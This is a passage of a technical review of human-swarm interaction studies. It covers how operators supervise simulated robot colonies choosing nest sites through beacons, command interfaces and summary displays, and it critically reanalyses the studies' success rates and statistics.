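The operator sees a map with the hub in the middle. Coloured circles mark the sites the operator has been told about, from dark red for poor to dark green for excellent. The robots have no live position tracking, so the map cannot show where they are once they leave the hub. Instead, a radial display around the hub shows how many robots are leaving and entering in each direction. When robots report a site, a smaller coloured circle called a robot marker appears on the map. The best-site indicator, a purple circle with a number beside it, marks the best site reported within a window of 1,000 time steps, or about 14 seconds at the speed of the user study.

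These elements let an operator roughly follow the decision. Traffic in all directions means the colony is still searching. Traffic mostly along one line means a favourite is emerging, and two strong streams suggest that two options are competing. The markers also let the operator check the map, since a red marker on a green circle means the robots' assessment conflicts with the outside information.

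The display shows much less about how close the colony is to a decision. It does not count supporters. A departing robot may be exploring or on its way to assess a site, two sites in the same direction share one stream, and the dancers inside the hub do not appear in the traffic. The best-site indicator shows quality, which may have little to do with support. A colony can converge on a mediocre site while the indicator points to a better one. If robots later stop visiting the better site, it drops out of the window and the indicator moves to one of the sites still in contention.

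It is also hard for the operator to tell what stage the decision has reached. The quorum forms at the site, so the operator cannot learn of it until the first pipers return home. Because pipers stop flying out to reassess, traffic to the winning site should fall just before the colony moves. An operator relying on the radial counts could mistake this drop for fading interest.

Crandall and colleagues hoped that the display would support prediction, the third level of situation awareness, because the direction in which robots leave suggests where they will end up. The operator still has to work out which site will win. Ashcraft and colleagues report no test of what their participants understood, so whether the display helps operators predict the outcome has not been measured. The 2017 design also included a warning that would have been easy to act on. The hub would estimate when each explorer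 was due back and alert the operator to a probable danger if many robots failed to return from one direction.

### Two kinds of beacon

Crandall and colleagues considered several ways to influence the colony, such as changing how long robots dance or dragging the edge of the radial display to send more explorers in one direction. They had already built "bug bait", which attracts exploring robots to a point on the map, and a "bug bomb", which drives them away from one. They deliberately limited each tool so that any robot might ignore it, its effect expired, and the operator had to wait before using it again. An operator who walked away therefore could not leave the robots stuck in one place, and Crandall and colleagues expected that a malicious or mistaken operator would struggle to push the colony towards a poor site.

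In the 2019 study, Ashcraft and colleagues used attracting beacons of two strengths. The weaker one, Attractor 0, affects only robots that are already exploring. When they enter its radius, they turn towards its centre with a probability of 0.8. Attractor 1 does the same but also draws some observing robots out of the hub. Those robots ignore any site outside a beacon's radius, so they can fly past a mediocre site that would otherwise have made them return to the hub.

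Attractor 0 loses its effect because the colony runs out of explorers. Suppose that 40 robots are exploring early on and that one in eight flies through the beacon's radius. The beacon then attracts 40 × 1/8 × 0.8 = 4 robots. Later, when most of the colony is assessing and dancing and only 4 robots are still exploring, the same beacon attracts 0.4 of a robot on average, while the dancers at the hub continue recruiting. Attractor 1 still works then because it can call observing robots, and robots that finish dancing rest and then observe. For an operator with Attractor 0, lock-in comes when few robots are still exploring, well before any robot pipes. With Attractor 1, the operator keeps some influence until the colony converges, although neither beacon can make a robot give up a site it already supports.

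Ashcraft and colleagues then simulated operators who were wrong. In one environment with four sites at equal distances, the operator trusted outside information and kept placing beacons on the same site for the whole run, whatever the robots reported. With Attractor 1, this operator could make the colony choose any of the four sites, regardless of quality. With Attractor 0, the colony chose the best site more often despite the operator. Beacons expired and robots could ignore them, but this evidently gave little protection against an operator who kept placing new ones.

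In another environment, traps surrounded the best site, and an operator unaware of them tried to attract robots there. The colony lost no more than 21% of its robots with Attractor 0 and at least 80% with Attractor 1, which could leave too few to converge on any site. Since the operator gave bad advice in both environments, these simulations measure only the harm from strong influence.

### Software that limits the operator's influence

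To keep the benefits of Attractor 1 without the damage, Ashcraft and colleagues wrote the Influence Verification and Adjustment Module (IVAM), a program that monitors robots entering and leaving the hub. When a beacon calls robots out in some direction, the IVAM releases only one to five of them, depending on the beacon's distance, and holds back any others until robots return from that direction. If the beacon lies behind traps, few or none come back, and the losses should stop at a handful. The cap depends on whether robots return, regardless of the site quality they report, so a beacon on a safe but poor site would keep receiving robots at a slower rate.

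They tested the program with two scripted operators before trying it on people. The fixed operator always placed beacons on the best site according to the initial map. The updating operator began the same way but moved its beacons to whichever site looked best as the robots' reports came in. It also slowed down slightly after about seven minutes. Both used Attractor 1 at three levels of influence: up to eight beacons at once (High), one beacon at a time (Low), or one beacon with the IVAM switched on. The map was either perfect, incomplete (missing some sites, including the best one), or mislabelled (sites in the right places, but most or all of the qualities wrong). The table gives the share of runs in which the colony chose the best site, with 30 runs for each combination.

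| Scripted operator | Influence | Perfect map | Missing sites | Mislabelled sites | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | High | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Fixed | Low | 100% | 0% | 3% | 34% |
| Fixed | IVAM | 97% | 23% | 37% | 52% |
| Updating | High | 67% | 37% | 33% | 46% |
| Updating | Low | 73% | 20% | 33% | 42% |
| Updating | IVAM | 93% | 37% | 60% | 63% |

Compared with High influence, the IVAM lost one run on the perfect map with the fixed operator but gained 7 and 11 runs on the faulty ones. It also had the best total with the updating operator. On these results, the limit worked as its designers intended.

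### The same test with people

Each of the 36 participants, 30 of them students, guided a colony of 100 robots three times, for a total of 108 runs. A participant had the same level of influence throughout but met a different environment and a different kind of map in each run. The environments were difficult for the robots but contained patterns that a person might recognise. A run lasted up to about 16 minutes, and a colony that had not converged by then counted as a failure. These are the runs in which the colony chose the best site:

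| Influence | Perfect map | Missing sites | Mislabelled sites | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 of 12 (50%) | 8 of 12 (67%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 25 of 36 (69%) |
| Low | 11 of 12 (92%) | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 22 of 36 (61%) |
| IVAM | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4 of 12 (33%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 18 of 36 (50%) |

The IVAM no longer had an advantage and came last overall. It is most comparable to Low influence, which also allowed one beacon at a time and differed only in having no cap.

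Operators helped the colony choose the best site. It did so in 65 of 108 runs (60%) with an operator, compared with 103 of 300 (34%) without one in the same three environments, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But when the best site was missing from the map, participants with Low influence or the IVAM succeeded in a third of their runs, about as often as the colony by itself.

Ashcraft and colleagues conclude that High influence is best when information is faulty, that Low influence is best when it is perfect, and that designers should not use the IVAM in its present form. Roundtree and colleagues repeat the first two conclusions in their survey as the study's result. The table shows that pattern, but each cell has only 12 runs, so one more or one fewer success changes the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Six successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true rate from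 about 25% to 75%.

The statistical tests support a weaker conclusion. Influence alone had no significant effect (p = 0.29), so the totals of 69%, 61% and 50% do not establish a ranking. Map quality had a significant effect (p = 0.034), as did its interaction with influence (p = 0.024), so the effect of a faulty map depended on how much influence the participant had. Recommending a level of influence for a given kind of map requires comparing cells in the same column. Only one of the nine such comparisons was significant, with High influence beating the IVAM when sites were mislabelled. The gap between 11 and 6 successes on the perfect map was not significant. Ashcraft and colleagues compared 36 pairs of cells and found eight significant differences at the usual 5% level, but a strict correction for that many comparisons would require p below about 0.0014, and their smallest value was 0.011.

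I would trust the interaction, then, and treat the rule about which level to use as a hypothesis for a larger study.

### Why strong influence did better with a wrong map

Participants with High influence used their beacons to explore. Ashcraft and colleagues observed that these participants placed beacons more freely and were more inclined to check whether the displayed information was right. A participant with eight beacons could send robots to several sites at once and compare their reports. Robots called by a beacon also flew past any sites outside its radius, so they could find a good site hidden behind a mediocre one. A participant with one beacon had to test sites one after another while the colony was already gathering support for a site.

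The number of beacons does not fully explain the results. Participants with High influence did best when the sites were mislabelled, although they placed the fewest beacons then, about 17 a minute compared with about 23 when sites were missing. A mislabelled map still shows where to look, whereas a missing site could be anywhere. The updating script also had eight beacons and the robots' reports, but it succeeded in only a third of its runs with mislabelled sites. It always favoured the best site it knew of, which may reveal less about the others than spreading the beacons around.

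When the operator's map is perfect, checking it adds no information and disturbs the colony. Every robot that a beacon calls out is away from the dancers and may return with news of another site, while the colony can finish only when all the robots at the hub are piping. Four of the six failures with High influence and a perfect map were runs that never converged. In the scripted runs with eight beacons and a perfect map, the fixed operator succeeded in all 30 runs, while the updating operator failed in 10, every time because the colony did not converge. The scripts differed mainly in whether the beacons moved, so moving them probably caused the failures. An operator whose map is right does best to leave the beacons in place, but cannot tell from the map alone whether it is right.

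The IVAM was designed to guard against operators who place beacons persistently, as both scripts did until the colony converged or time ran out. The limit contained the scripts, but few participants behaved like them. Participants with High influence could have placed about 67 beacons a minute but placed 19.5 on average, and since each beacon lasted about 7 seconds, they had only two or three active at a time. Participants also changed their minds when the robots' reports contradicted the map. A cap on robots hinders an operator who is trying to correct a bad idea more than one who is pressing it, and Ashcraft accordingly describes the software as successful with simulated input and unsuccessful with people.

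### Colonies that never decided

Some failures were wrong choices and others were colonies that never chose at all. Separating them changes the picture of High influence considerably:

| Influence | Chose the best site | Chose another site | Never converged |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25 | 4 | 7 |
| Low | 22 | 13 | 1 |
| IVAM | 18 | 12 | 6 |

With High influence, 25 of the 29 colonies that converged (86%) chose the best site, compared with 22 of 35 (63%) with Low influence and 18 of 30 (60%) with the IVAM. Participants with eight beacons seldom led the colony to the wrong site, and their main problem was getting it to converge. Among the runs that converged, the average times were similar, at 6.8 minutes for High influence, 6.4 for Low and 6.8 for the IVAM. Counting each run that never converged as 16 minutes raises the averages to about 8.6, 6.7 and 8.3 minutes.

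The operators themselves were one cause, because constantly placing beacons on many sites, or even on a single site, could keep the colony from meeting its condition for convergence. This is a form of neglect benevolence, since the colony would have finished sooner if the operator had left it alone. Ashcraft and colleagues saw this mostly with High influence, and noted that some participants, but not all, realised they were giving too much input.

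Colonies could also become permanently split between two sites of similar quality. The operator then needed more influence to push the colony towards one site, but the IVAM let out too few robots. A single cap therefore cannot solve both problems. An operator looking at an undecided colony would first have to know which problem it had, and the radial display offers only indirect clues, such as two steady streams of traffic that persist when the beacons are gone.

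The design of the robots probably contributed to the splits. The bee model behind the simulator has no stop signal, and Nevai and colleagues describe equilibria in which bees remain interested in both sites. Without enough cross-inhibition, which stop signals provide, a colony stays deadlocked between two equal options. Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, showed that better options need less of it. The same strength of cross-inhibition can therefore let a colony choose quickly between two good sites but leave it undecided between two poor ones, which gives a scout time to find a third. If nothing better turns up, gradually increasing cross-inhibition breaks the deadlock. Robots could do this on a timer, or an operator could use a single command that favours neither site.

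A split between similar sites mostly just delays the decision. *Performance Prediction of Hub-Based Swarms* (Jain, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same laboratory, reports simulations in which colonies of ten robots chose between two sites. A small difference in site quality hardly affected the quality of the outcome, since either site would do. When the sites differed by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the colony always converged quickly, but when they differed by 0.2, it took longer the worse the sites were. An operator who could see that two leading sites were nearly equal would have good reason to settle the choice by picking either one.

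### Letting the operator make the final choice

Participants seemed to spend most of each run trying to get the colony to converge. Ashcraft and colleagues therefore suggest letting the human make the final choice, and expect this to save a good deal of time with little change in which sites get chosen.

Their results make this suggestion plausible for High influence. If the participants in the seven undecided runs had picked the best site as reliably as the colonies that converged, the success rate would have risen from 69% to about 86%. The case is weaker for Low influence, where the colony chose the wrong site in 13 of the 14 failures. A final say would have helped in those runs only if the participant knew better than the colony, and Ashcraft and colleagues do not report which site participants believed was best. The experiment had no condition in which people made the choice, so the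 suggestion remains untested.

Giving the operator the final say also brings back the single point of failure. The stubborn operator in the four-site simulation needed a series of beacons to impose a bad choice, but with the final say would need only one click. Restricting the choice to sites that robots have visited and reported, or making the operator wait for several reports, would offer some protection against a wrong map. Cody and colleagues later gave operators some of this authority through commands to investigate, abandon or decide on a site.

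A veto is a more cautious arrangement. In *Multi-human Management of Robotic Swarms*, Grosh and Goodrich (2020) simulated several colonies, each with a scripted operator who could promote a site to the observing robots at the hub. The robots ignored this command about two thirds of the time. The operator could also reject the site the colony was about to take, and the robots could not refuse that order. Those considering the site forgot it and went back to resting or observing, so lock-in came later than it would have with beacons, and the colony still had to find another site itself. Each operator could use the veto only once per run. Grosh and Goodrich were comparing ways of organising a group of operators and never ran the colonies without the veto, so how much it improves the choice is unknown.

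## Supervising four colonies at once with an icon for each stage of the decision

An operator with a veto or a final say needs to know when to use it, but traffic around a hub is poor evidence of how far a decision has progressed. Cody and colleagues built a display that shows the stage of the decision directly. One person uses it to supervise four colonies of 200 simulated drones each, and can speed up, slow down or redirect their choices with three commands. The corrected decision algorithm described below comes from Cody's doctoral dissertation, *Discrete Consensus Decisions in Human-Collective Teams* (2018). The experiment was published as a preprint in 2020 and in a journal as *Human-Collective Collaborative Target Selection* (2021).

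The four hubs start 600 metres apart at the corners of a square. Each colony searches up to 500 metres from its hub, so the search areas overlap. Four options lie around each hub, and a colony has to find the best one within reach, move its hub there and then choose again. The operator has to keep two colonies from choosing the same option, because only the first to arrive can settle there and the other returns to its old hub.

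### What the icons show

Cody and colleagues call their display the Collective Interface. Each colony appears on a map as a white box with a Roman numeral and four quadrants, labelled U, F, C and X for uncommitted, favouring, committed and executing. A quadrant becomes more opaque as more robots enter that stage. U is bright at the start of a decision, and the brightness moves through F and C to X. X also includes robots that are preparing to leave or have already arrived at the new site.

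Reported options appear as numbered squares. The upper half of a square turns green when two supporters have returned to the hub, and a brighter green means higher estimated quality. The lower half is blue and brightens as support grows. When more than 30% of a colony (60 robots) supports an option, its square gets a blue outline. The outline turns green when robots begin moving to that option, and a green box then travels across the map from the old hub to the new one.

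The blue outline signals that commitment is near, but it doesn't indicate a majority, since three options could pass 30% at the same time. It is also not entirely clear what triggers commitment. Cody and colleagues describe robots committing after a run of 15 matching messages, so no fixed share of the colony triggers the change. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) describes the same system as committing at 60 supporters and moving at 100. These figures probably approximate what the message test produces.

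To see exact numbers, the operator has to right-click a colony, which opens a window with the number of robots in each stage, or an option, which lists its support from each colony. That list matters where search areas overlap, because the blue half of an option's square shows only the largest support from any one colony and doesn't identify that colony. Left-clicking a colony outlines the options within its reach in white if they have supporters, in yellow if they have none, and in red if the operator has told the colony to ignore them.

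### Three commands that stop working at different times

The *investigate* command turns ten uncommitted robots, or 5% of the colony, into supporters of an option the operator picks. The operator can repeat it to add more. The *abandon* command makes an option's supporters uncommitted again when they are in the hub, and the colony ignores that option for the rest of the decision. The operator needs to issue *abandon* only once, and it is the only one of the three commands that the operator can cancel.

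*Decide* commits only two robots, 1% of the colony, to an option, but committed robots convert the deliberating robots they meet, so the others soon follow. The interface refuses the command if less than 30% of the colony supports the option. This prevents an operator from imposing an option that the robots have barely examined with a single click, although several *investigate* commands followed by *decide* would come close to that.

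Each command acts on robots in a particular stage. Investigate works only on uncommitted robots and abandon only on those favouring an option, while none of the three commands releases a committed robot. The operator can issue decide only once an option has 60 supporters. According to Roundtree and colleagues, lock-in happens when an option reaches 50% support, or earlier if the operator issues decide.

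Robots receive commands only inside the hub, so an exploring robot does not get a command until it returns. A log on the screen marks each investigate command with a green light, which turns red after ten robots have acknowledged the command. Cody and colleagues suspect that some operators overlooked the log, saw no immediate change in the icons and gave the same command again. They suggest adding the words "in progress" and "executed" to the lights.

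### The original algorithm and its bias towards nearby options

The experiment compares two algorithms by which a colony can decide. The first follows the design by Reina and colleagues, with the quorum stages added. If $v_i$ is the quality of option *i*, $N_i$ the number of its supporters, $N$ the size of the colony and $\tau_i$ the round-trip time to the option, its main probabilities per time step are:

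$$P_{\text{recruit},i} = \frac{v_i N_i}{N}, \qquad P_{\text{inhibit},i} = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{v_j N_j}{N}, \qquad P_{\text{return},i} = \frac{1}{\tau_i}$$

The first is the chance that an uncommitted robot in the hub joins option *i*. The second is the chance that a supporter of *i* becomes uncommitted through contact with supporters of other options, and the third is the chance that a robot inspecting *i* returns to the hub.

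Distance affects the decision through the third formula. A round trip takes a drone 18 seconds to an option 150 metres away and 42 seconds to one 350 metres away, so a supporter of the nearer option can return to the hub up to 2.3 times as often to recruit and inhibit. Explorers also find near options sooner. Quality in the experiment varies only between 0.7 and 1.0, so a shorter distance can easily outweigh higher quality.

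### How the corrected algorithm compensates for distance

The corrected algorithm makes supporters of nearby options wait in the hub before they recruit. After each inspection, the chance per time step that the wait ends is

$$P_{\text{end wait},i} = \frac{v_i}{\tau_{\max} - \tau_i}$$

where $\tau_{\max}$ is the round-trip time to the most distant possible option. The average wait is the inverse, $(\tau_{\max} - \tau_i)/v_i$. If the most distant option is at the 500-metre limit, $\tau_{\max}$ is 60 seconds. A supporter of a perfect option at 150 metres then flies for 18 seconds and waits 42 on average, while a supporter of a perfect option at 350 metres flies for 42 and waits 18. Both are ready to recruit after about a minute. A nearby option of quality 0.7 takes longer, about 78 seconds, because the wait also depends on quality. Supporters of rival options can inhibit a robot while it waits.

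A similar delay follows the first discovery of an option:

$$P_{\text{end discovery wait},i} = \frac{v_i}{1/g(d_{\max}) - 1/g(d_i)}$$

Here $g(d)$ is the estimated chance per time step that an explorer discovers an option at distance $d$, so $1/g(d)$ is the expected time to find it. The robot waits for roughly the extra time it would have needed to find the most distant option, or longer if the option it found is poor. This wait reduces the head start that close options get.

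The algorithm also makes supporters of distant options more active once they start to recruit. It multiplies their recruitment and inhibition by $M_i = d_i/d_{\min}$, the distance of their option relative to the minimum site distance:

$$P^{M}_{\text{recruit},i} = M_i \frac{v_i N_i}{N}, \qquad P^{M}_{\text{inhibit},i} = \sum_{j \neq i} M_j \frac{v_j N_j}{N}$$

If the minimum distance is 150 metres, $M_i$ for an option at 350 metres is 2.3. Five supporters of a perfect option at that distance recruit as strongly as about 13 supporters of an option with quality 0.9 at 150 metres. Because both corrections favour distant options, the colony could overcorrect and neglect a nearby option that really is the best. In the simulations, the colony was no less accurate than with the original algorithm, but it was much slower.

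In a third version, used as the baseline, Cody and colleagues switched off recruitment and cross-inhibition, so the robots explore and assess options but cannot agree on one. The operator has to build support for an option with investigate commands and then issue a decide command.

### A worked example of a closing window

The numbers in this illustration are invented, except for the colony's size and the rules for the commands. A colony of 200 robots runs the original algorithm. Option A is poor but nearby, and option B is the best but far away. A gains 20 supporters every half minute. The last three columns show how many investigate commands B would need if the colony's state stopped changing, and how many commands there are enough uncommitted robots for.

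| Time | A | B | Other options | Uncommitted | For B to overtake A | For B to reach 60 | Commands available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:45 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 160 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 1:15 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 120 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 1:45 | 60 | 15 | 45 | 80 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 2:15 | 80 | 15 | 55 | 50 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Each command moves ten uncommitted robots. At 0:45, two commands put B in the lead. By 2:15, B has fallen further behind and would need seven, but only enough uncommitted robots remain for five.

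B does not have to lead, because the operator can issue decide once B has 60 supporters. However, support keeps changing while the operator clicks. Suppose that each command takes ten seconds. An operator who starts at 1:15 needs five commands, or 50 seconds. By then B has 60 supporters and A about 73, so decide is available just in time. An operator who starts 30 seconds later, at 1:45, also needs five commands but is too late. In that time A would gain another 33 robots and B another 50 if enough were available, but only 80 are left, and the other options are recruiting too. A would be near 93 supporters and about to reach lock-in at 100.

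The example leaves out B's own recruitment and inhibition, which would help the operator. It also leaves out the greater share of time that supporters of a distant option spend in the air, which would hinder the operator. Including these effects would move the deadline, but investigate would still weaken as uncommitted robots became scarce.

The abandon command is much stronger at this stage. At 1:45, using it once against A would release A's 60 supporters as they passed through the hub, provided they had not yet committed. The uncommitted pool would grow from 80 to as many as 140, and A would be eliminated. If the operator has misjudged A, the command removes a good option just as quickly.

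### Results with and without an operator

Cody and colleagues first ran the two algorithms without people, ten times on each of 28 randomly generated trials. They then recruited 28 operators from Vanderbilt University and its surroundings. Each operator used the original algorithm, the corrected one and the baseline, with five minutes of practice and then a trial of about 20 minutes for each. The analysis covers 12 decisions per trial. An initial decision was easy if the best option was the closest to the hub and hard if it was the farthest. The difficulty of later decisions depended on where the colony had moved.

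| Colony | Success, easy | Success, hard | Minutes, easy | Minutes, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, alone | 70.5% | 6.8% | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Original, with operator | 95.3% | 56.3% | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Corrected, alone | 76.7% | 64.0% | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Corrected, with operator | 94.4% | 81.4% | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Baseline, with operator | 95.9% | 88.5% | 4.7 | 6.2 |

On hard decisions, the original algorithm did worse than random guessing, which would have been right 12.5% of the time even with eight options in range. The colony quickly settled on a poor option nearby, sometimes after its robots had found the best one.

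Operators raised the success rate on these hard decisions from 6.8% to 56.3%, which implies that 63 of the 144 still went wrong. Even unsupervised, the corrected algorithm did slightly better, at 64.0%, but it took about a minute and a half longer. Adding an operator raised its success rate to 81.4%.

According to the abstracts of both versions, the corrected algorithm was 57% more accurate than the original on hard decisions without supervision and 25% more accurate with supervision. Both figures are differences in percentage points. In relative terms, the corrected algorithm succeeded more than nine times as often without an operator and about 45% more often with one.

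On hard decisions, operators made the original algorithm a minute slower and the corrected one about 1.1 minutes faster. They had to hold the original colony back until the robots had gathered support for the distant option. The corrected colony was already moving towards the best option more often than not, so operators could save time by finishing the process early.

The baseline had the highest success rate, but its lead over the corrected algorithm was not statistically significant. Operators always used the baseline last, after about 40 minutes with the other two, and faced the easy decisions before the hard ones. Practice could explain some of the baseline's accuracy, but not why it was the slowest, since experience should have made people faster.

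### How often operators stepped in

The command rates in this table are per minute for each decision. An intervention is an abandon command against an option that already had at least 10% support, and interventions are counted over an operator's whole trial.

| | Original | Corrected | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All commands | 0.57 | 0.66 | 1.33 |
| Investigate | 0.44 | 0.47 | 1.07 |
| Decide | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
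| Abandon | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Interventions per operator | 4.8 | 2.2 | 5.0 |

With four colonies deciding in parallel, the baseline rate is about five commands a minute, or one every 11 seconds. The operator in the worked example is assumed to give commands at close to that rate, but all to one colony.

Cody and colleagues conclude that the corrected algorithm requires less operator influence than the original. Although the command rates do not support this, since operators gave slightly more commands with the corrected version, interventions fell by more than half and success depended less on what the operator did. On hard decisions, success was strongly correlated with the rate of investigate commands under the original algorithm (r = 0.62) but not under the corrected one. Success with the original algorithm also rose with operators' scores on a test of spatial reasoning, most clearly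 on hard decisions (r = 0.36). There was no such link with the other two versions.

These correlations do not prove that more commands caused better decisions, because attentive operators may both give more commands and choose better. Slower decisions were also more often correct when operators supervised the original algorithm on hard problems (r = 0.51), but the correlation was similar in runs without people (r = 0.44). When the best option is distant, a quick decision usually means that a nearby one has won, so some of the apparent benefit of delay comes from where the options are.

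In a later analysis of the same 28 operators, Roundtree and colleagues found that operators issued 1.8 investigate commands and 0.5 decide commands per decision with the corrected algorithm, compared with 4.7 and 1.0 with the baseline. An operator starting with no supporters would need six investigate commands to gather the 60 that a decide command requires, so robots in the baseline must have supplied some of the support through their own discoveries.

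The counts of abandon commands are harder to interpret. Roundtree and colleagues report 0.09 per decision with the corrected algorithm, or about one per operator over 12 decisions, yet the same operators averaged 2.2 interventions, each of which required an abandon command. They could not assign interventions to particular decisions, so the count per decision probably misses some, and comparisons between algorithms are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

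The highest-valued option was the one abandoned 44% of the time with the corrected algorithm and 21% of the time with the baseline. These must be shares of abandoned options, not of all decisions, because 88% of decisions with the corrected algorithm ended at the best option. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that operators were overloaded or could not tell the shades of green apart. Operators may also have been keeping two colonies away from the same option, as instructed, in which case abandoning the best option for one colony could have been correct.

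The display also led operators to repeat abandon commands that had already worked. When a hub moved, a few robots sometimes got lost and never received the order to give up an option. The window for that option still showed a little support, and operators may have tried to bring it down to zero. Repeated commands were a small problem on average, but for some operators they made up over a fifth of the total. Roundtree and colleagues propose showing zero support as soon as the operator abandons an option and reporting the number of lost robots separately.

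### Situation awareness and time pressure

After each trial, operators filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. The table shows the share of probe questions they answered correctly at each level of situation awareness, and the weighted scores for two kinds of workload. Higher scores mean greater demand.

| | Original | Corrected | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, what is happening | 86% | 92% | 94% |
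| Level 2, what it means | 87% | 88% | 91% |
| Level 3, what will happen next | 79% | 90% | 77% |
| Mental demand | 22.2 | 23.6 | 16.5 |
| Time pressure | 11.6 | 10.9 | 7.5 |

Operators knew what the colonies were doing under all three conditions, but they predicted what the colonies would do most accurately with the corrected algorithm. The difference at level 3 was statistically significant (p = 0.02), despite the small number of questions. The advantage may come as much from the algorithm's slower pace as from its logic, because operators have more time to see where a slowly changing colony is going.

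The baseline result seems odd at first, because the colony could not finish a decision without the operator, who should therefore have been able to predict the next step. Cody and colleagues suggest that giving so many commands left people too busy, and the later analysis by Roundtree and colleagues fits this. Operators were in the middle of an action for 67% of probe questions with the baseline and 47% with the corrected algorithm. In both cases they nearly always returned to the action and completed it.

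Roundtree and colleagues found that 16 of the 24 probe questions relied on information in the pop-up windows, so the high scores do not show that the icons alone were sufficient. The window for the option an operator eventually chose was open for 31% of the decision time with the corrected algorithm and 44% with the baseline. Operators had good reason to want numbers, because the decide command works only at 60 robots, and opacity can show that support is growing but hardly whether it stands at 55 or 60. A fading U quadrant is also a poor guide to how many more investigate commands the colony can fill.

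Both algorithms that could decide by themselves put operators under more time pressure and demanded more mental effort than the baseline. Cody and colleagues suggest this was because these colonies would choose whether or not the operator had acted, so operators had to make any correction before the colony chose. Practice may also have made the baseline feel easier. The final rankings cannot settle this. All 28 operators ranked the baseline last for responsiveness and first for ease of understanding, and this unanimity raises the suspicion that the order of the trials or the way the answers were recorded shaped the result.

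### Racing a fast, biased colony

The original algorithm leaves little time for correction. Without an operator, it took an average of 3.2 minutes to make a hard decision, including the flight to the new site. An operator who divided that time equally among four colonies would have 48 seconds for each. With the corrected algorithm, which took 5.8 minutes, the operator would have 87 seconds for each.

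In practice the operator has less usable time, because distance delays information about an option as well as the robots' support for it. The best option's square turns green only after two supporters have made the long flight back, and meanwhile the nearby option gains supporters. If the operator waits for a reliable estimate of the distant option, few uncommitted robots may remain by the time it arrives. Acting earlier means holding back the nearby option before knowing that there is a better one.

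Waiting for the display's warning makes this worse. The blue outline marks an option with at least 60 supporters, and by the thresholds Roundtree and colleagues give, the option locks in at 100. With the corrected algorithm, operators who issued the decide command did so an average of 39 seconds after support had passed 30%. That was soon enough to confirm a choice they liked, but to reverse one they would have had to abandon the leading option or build up support for a rival in about the same time, while watching three other colonies.

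The experiment supports this account only indirectly. Cody and colleagues did not vary when operators could act, and they do not report how much support the options had when commands arrived. The 63 failures on hard decisions could include cases in which the operator intervened too late, never noticed the problem, or backed the wrong option. A direct test would have the same operators intervene at different fixed levels of support.

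The corrected algorithm eases the race between options by delaying support for nearby ones until reports from farther away have had time to arrive. The baseline removes the race, since the colony cannot commit until its operator issues the decide command. But a baseline colony never chooses if the operator is busy with the other three colonies or loses the connection to the colony's hub.

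## The same decision shown as individual robots or as summary icons

The operators in Cody and colleagues' experiment followed each colony through summary icons (four shaded quadrants and a scatter of coloured squares) instead of individual robots, and opened pop-up windows for numbers. Many swarm displays draw every robot, on the assumption that people who can watch the robots fly out, return and change sides will understand what the group is doing. Roundtree and colleagues tested that assumption by giving a second group of operators the same task and commands, but a map with 800 moving dots. These operators understood less and made worse choices than those with the icons, although the dots may not account for the whole difference.

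### What 800 dots show about a decision

The dot display, called the Individual Agents interface, marks hubs and options with numbered rectangles and draws each robot as a dot at its current position. The dot is yellow if the robot is uncommitted, green if it is favouring an option, and blue if it is committed or executing. An option's whole rectangle turns green to show its quality, whereas the icon display uses only half a square. As in the icon display, a pop-up window gives exact numbers.

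An operator can follow some of the process without opening a window. Early in a decision, yellow dots scatter around the hub. As an option gains supporters, green dots shuttle between it and the hub, forming a line. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that seeing this movement helped operators understand the colonies while opening fewer windows. When the colony moves, blue dots leave for the new site.

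Progress towards commitment is harder to read. Robots that favour an option are green whichever option it is, so the operator has to infer a robot's choice from where it flies. Where two search areas overlap, the operator also can't tell from the colour which colony a robot belongs to. When the operator selects a colony, a white outline marks the options that its robots favour, but it doesn't show how many robots favour each one. Only the icon display draws a blue outline around an option at 30%. The robots' dots turn blue when they commit and stay blue when they execute the decision, so the colour doesn't show when the colony has started to move and the operator can no longer influence it.

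The robots debate in the hub, where dots are hardest to read. Each dot covers 64 pixels and the hub's rectangle covers 2,464, so about 38 dots would fill it, but a colony has 200 robots. The operator can issue *decide* if 65 robots support an option but not if only 55 do, and nobody could see that difference in dots packed so closely.

### Accuracy, understanding and the moment of commitment

The table compares the two groups, each of 28 operators, when they supervised colonies running the corrected algorithm. It covers each operator's first 12 decisions.

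| | Dots | Icons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to all probe questions | 65% | 90% |
| Level 1, what is happening | 59% | 92% |
| Level 2, what it means | 72% | 88% |
| Level 3, what will happen next | 65% | 90% |
| Best option chosen, all decisions | 75% | 88% |
| Best option chosen, easy decisions | 81% | 94% |
| Best option chosen, hard decisions | 66% | 81% |
| Average decision time | 4.3 min | 4.0 min |
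| *Decide* commands per decision | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Delay from 30% support to *decide* | 0.68 min | 0.65 min |
| Share of decision time with the chosen option's window open | 22% | 31% |
| Best option's share of abandoned options | 32% | 44% |

The largest gap in understanding was at level 1, which is surprising because dots show what is happening more directly than icons do. The gap arose partly because questions such as "What collectives are investigating Target 3?" required operators with dots to trace them back to one or more hubs as they moved. These operators also often confused the Roman numerals labelling colonies with the ordinary numbers labelling options. Both displays use these labels, but the dot display puts both kinds in the middle of similar rectangles.

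Without an operator, the colonies chose the best option in about 74% of simulated decisions. Operators who saw dots therefore improved accuracy by about one percentage point, while those who saw icons improved it by about 14. Operators with dots may still have changed many decisions, since correcting some and spoiling as many others would leave the average unchanged. They did save time compared with the colonies alone, which needed 4.8 minutes.

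Roundtree and colleagues nevertheless report that people shown dots were significantly more accurate than the colony alone. Their test appears to compare single human decisions, each scored 0 or 100, with simulation results averaged over several runs. A rank-based test can give a significant result because of this difference in scoring, even when the averages hardly differ, so the result is weak evidence that the operators helped.

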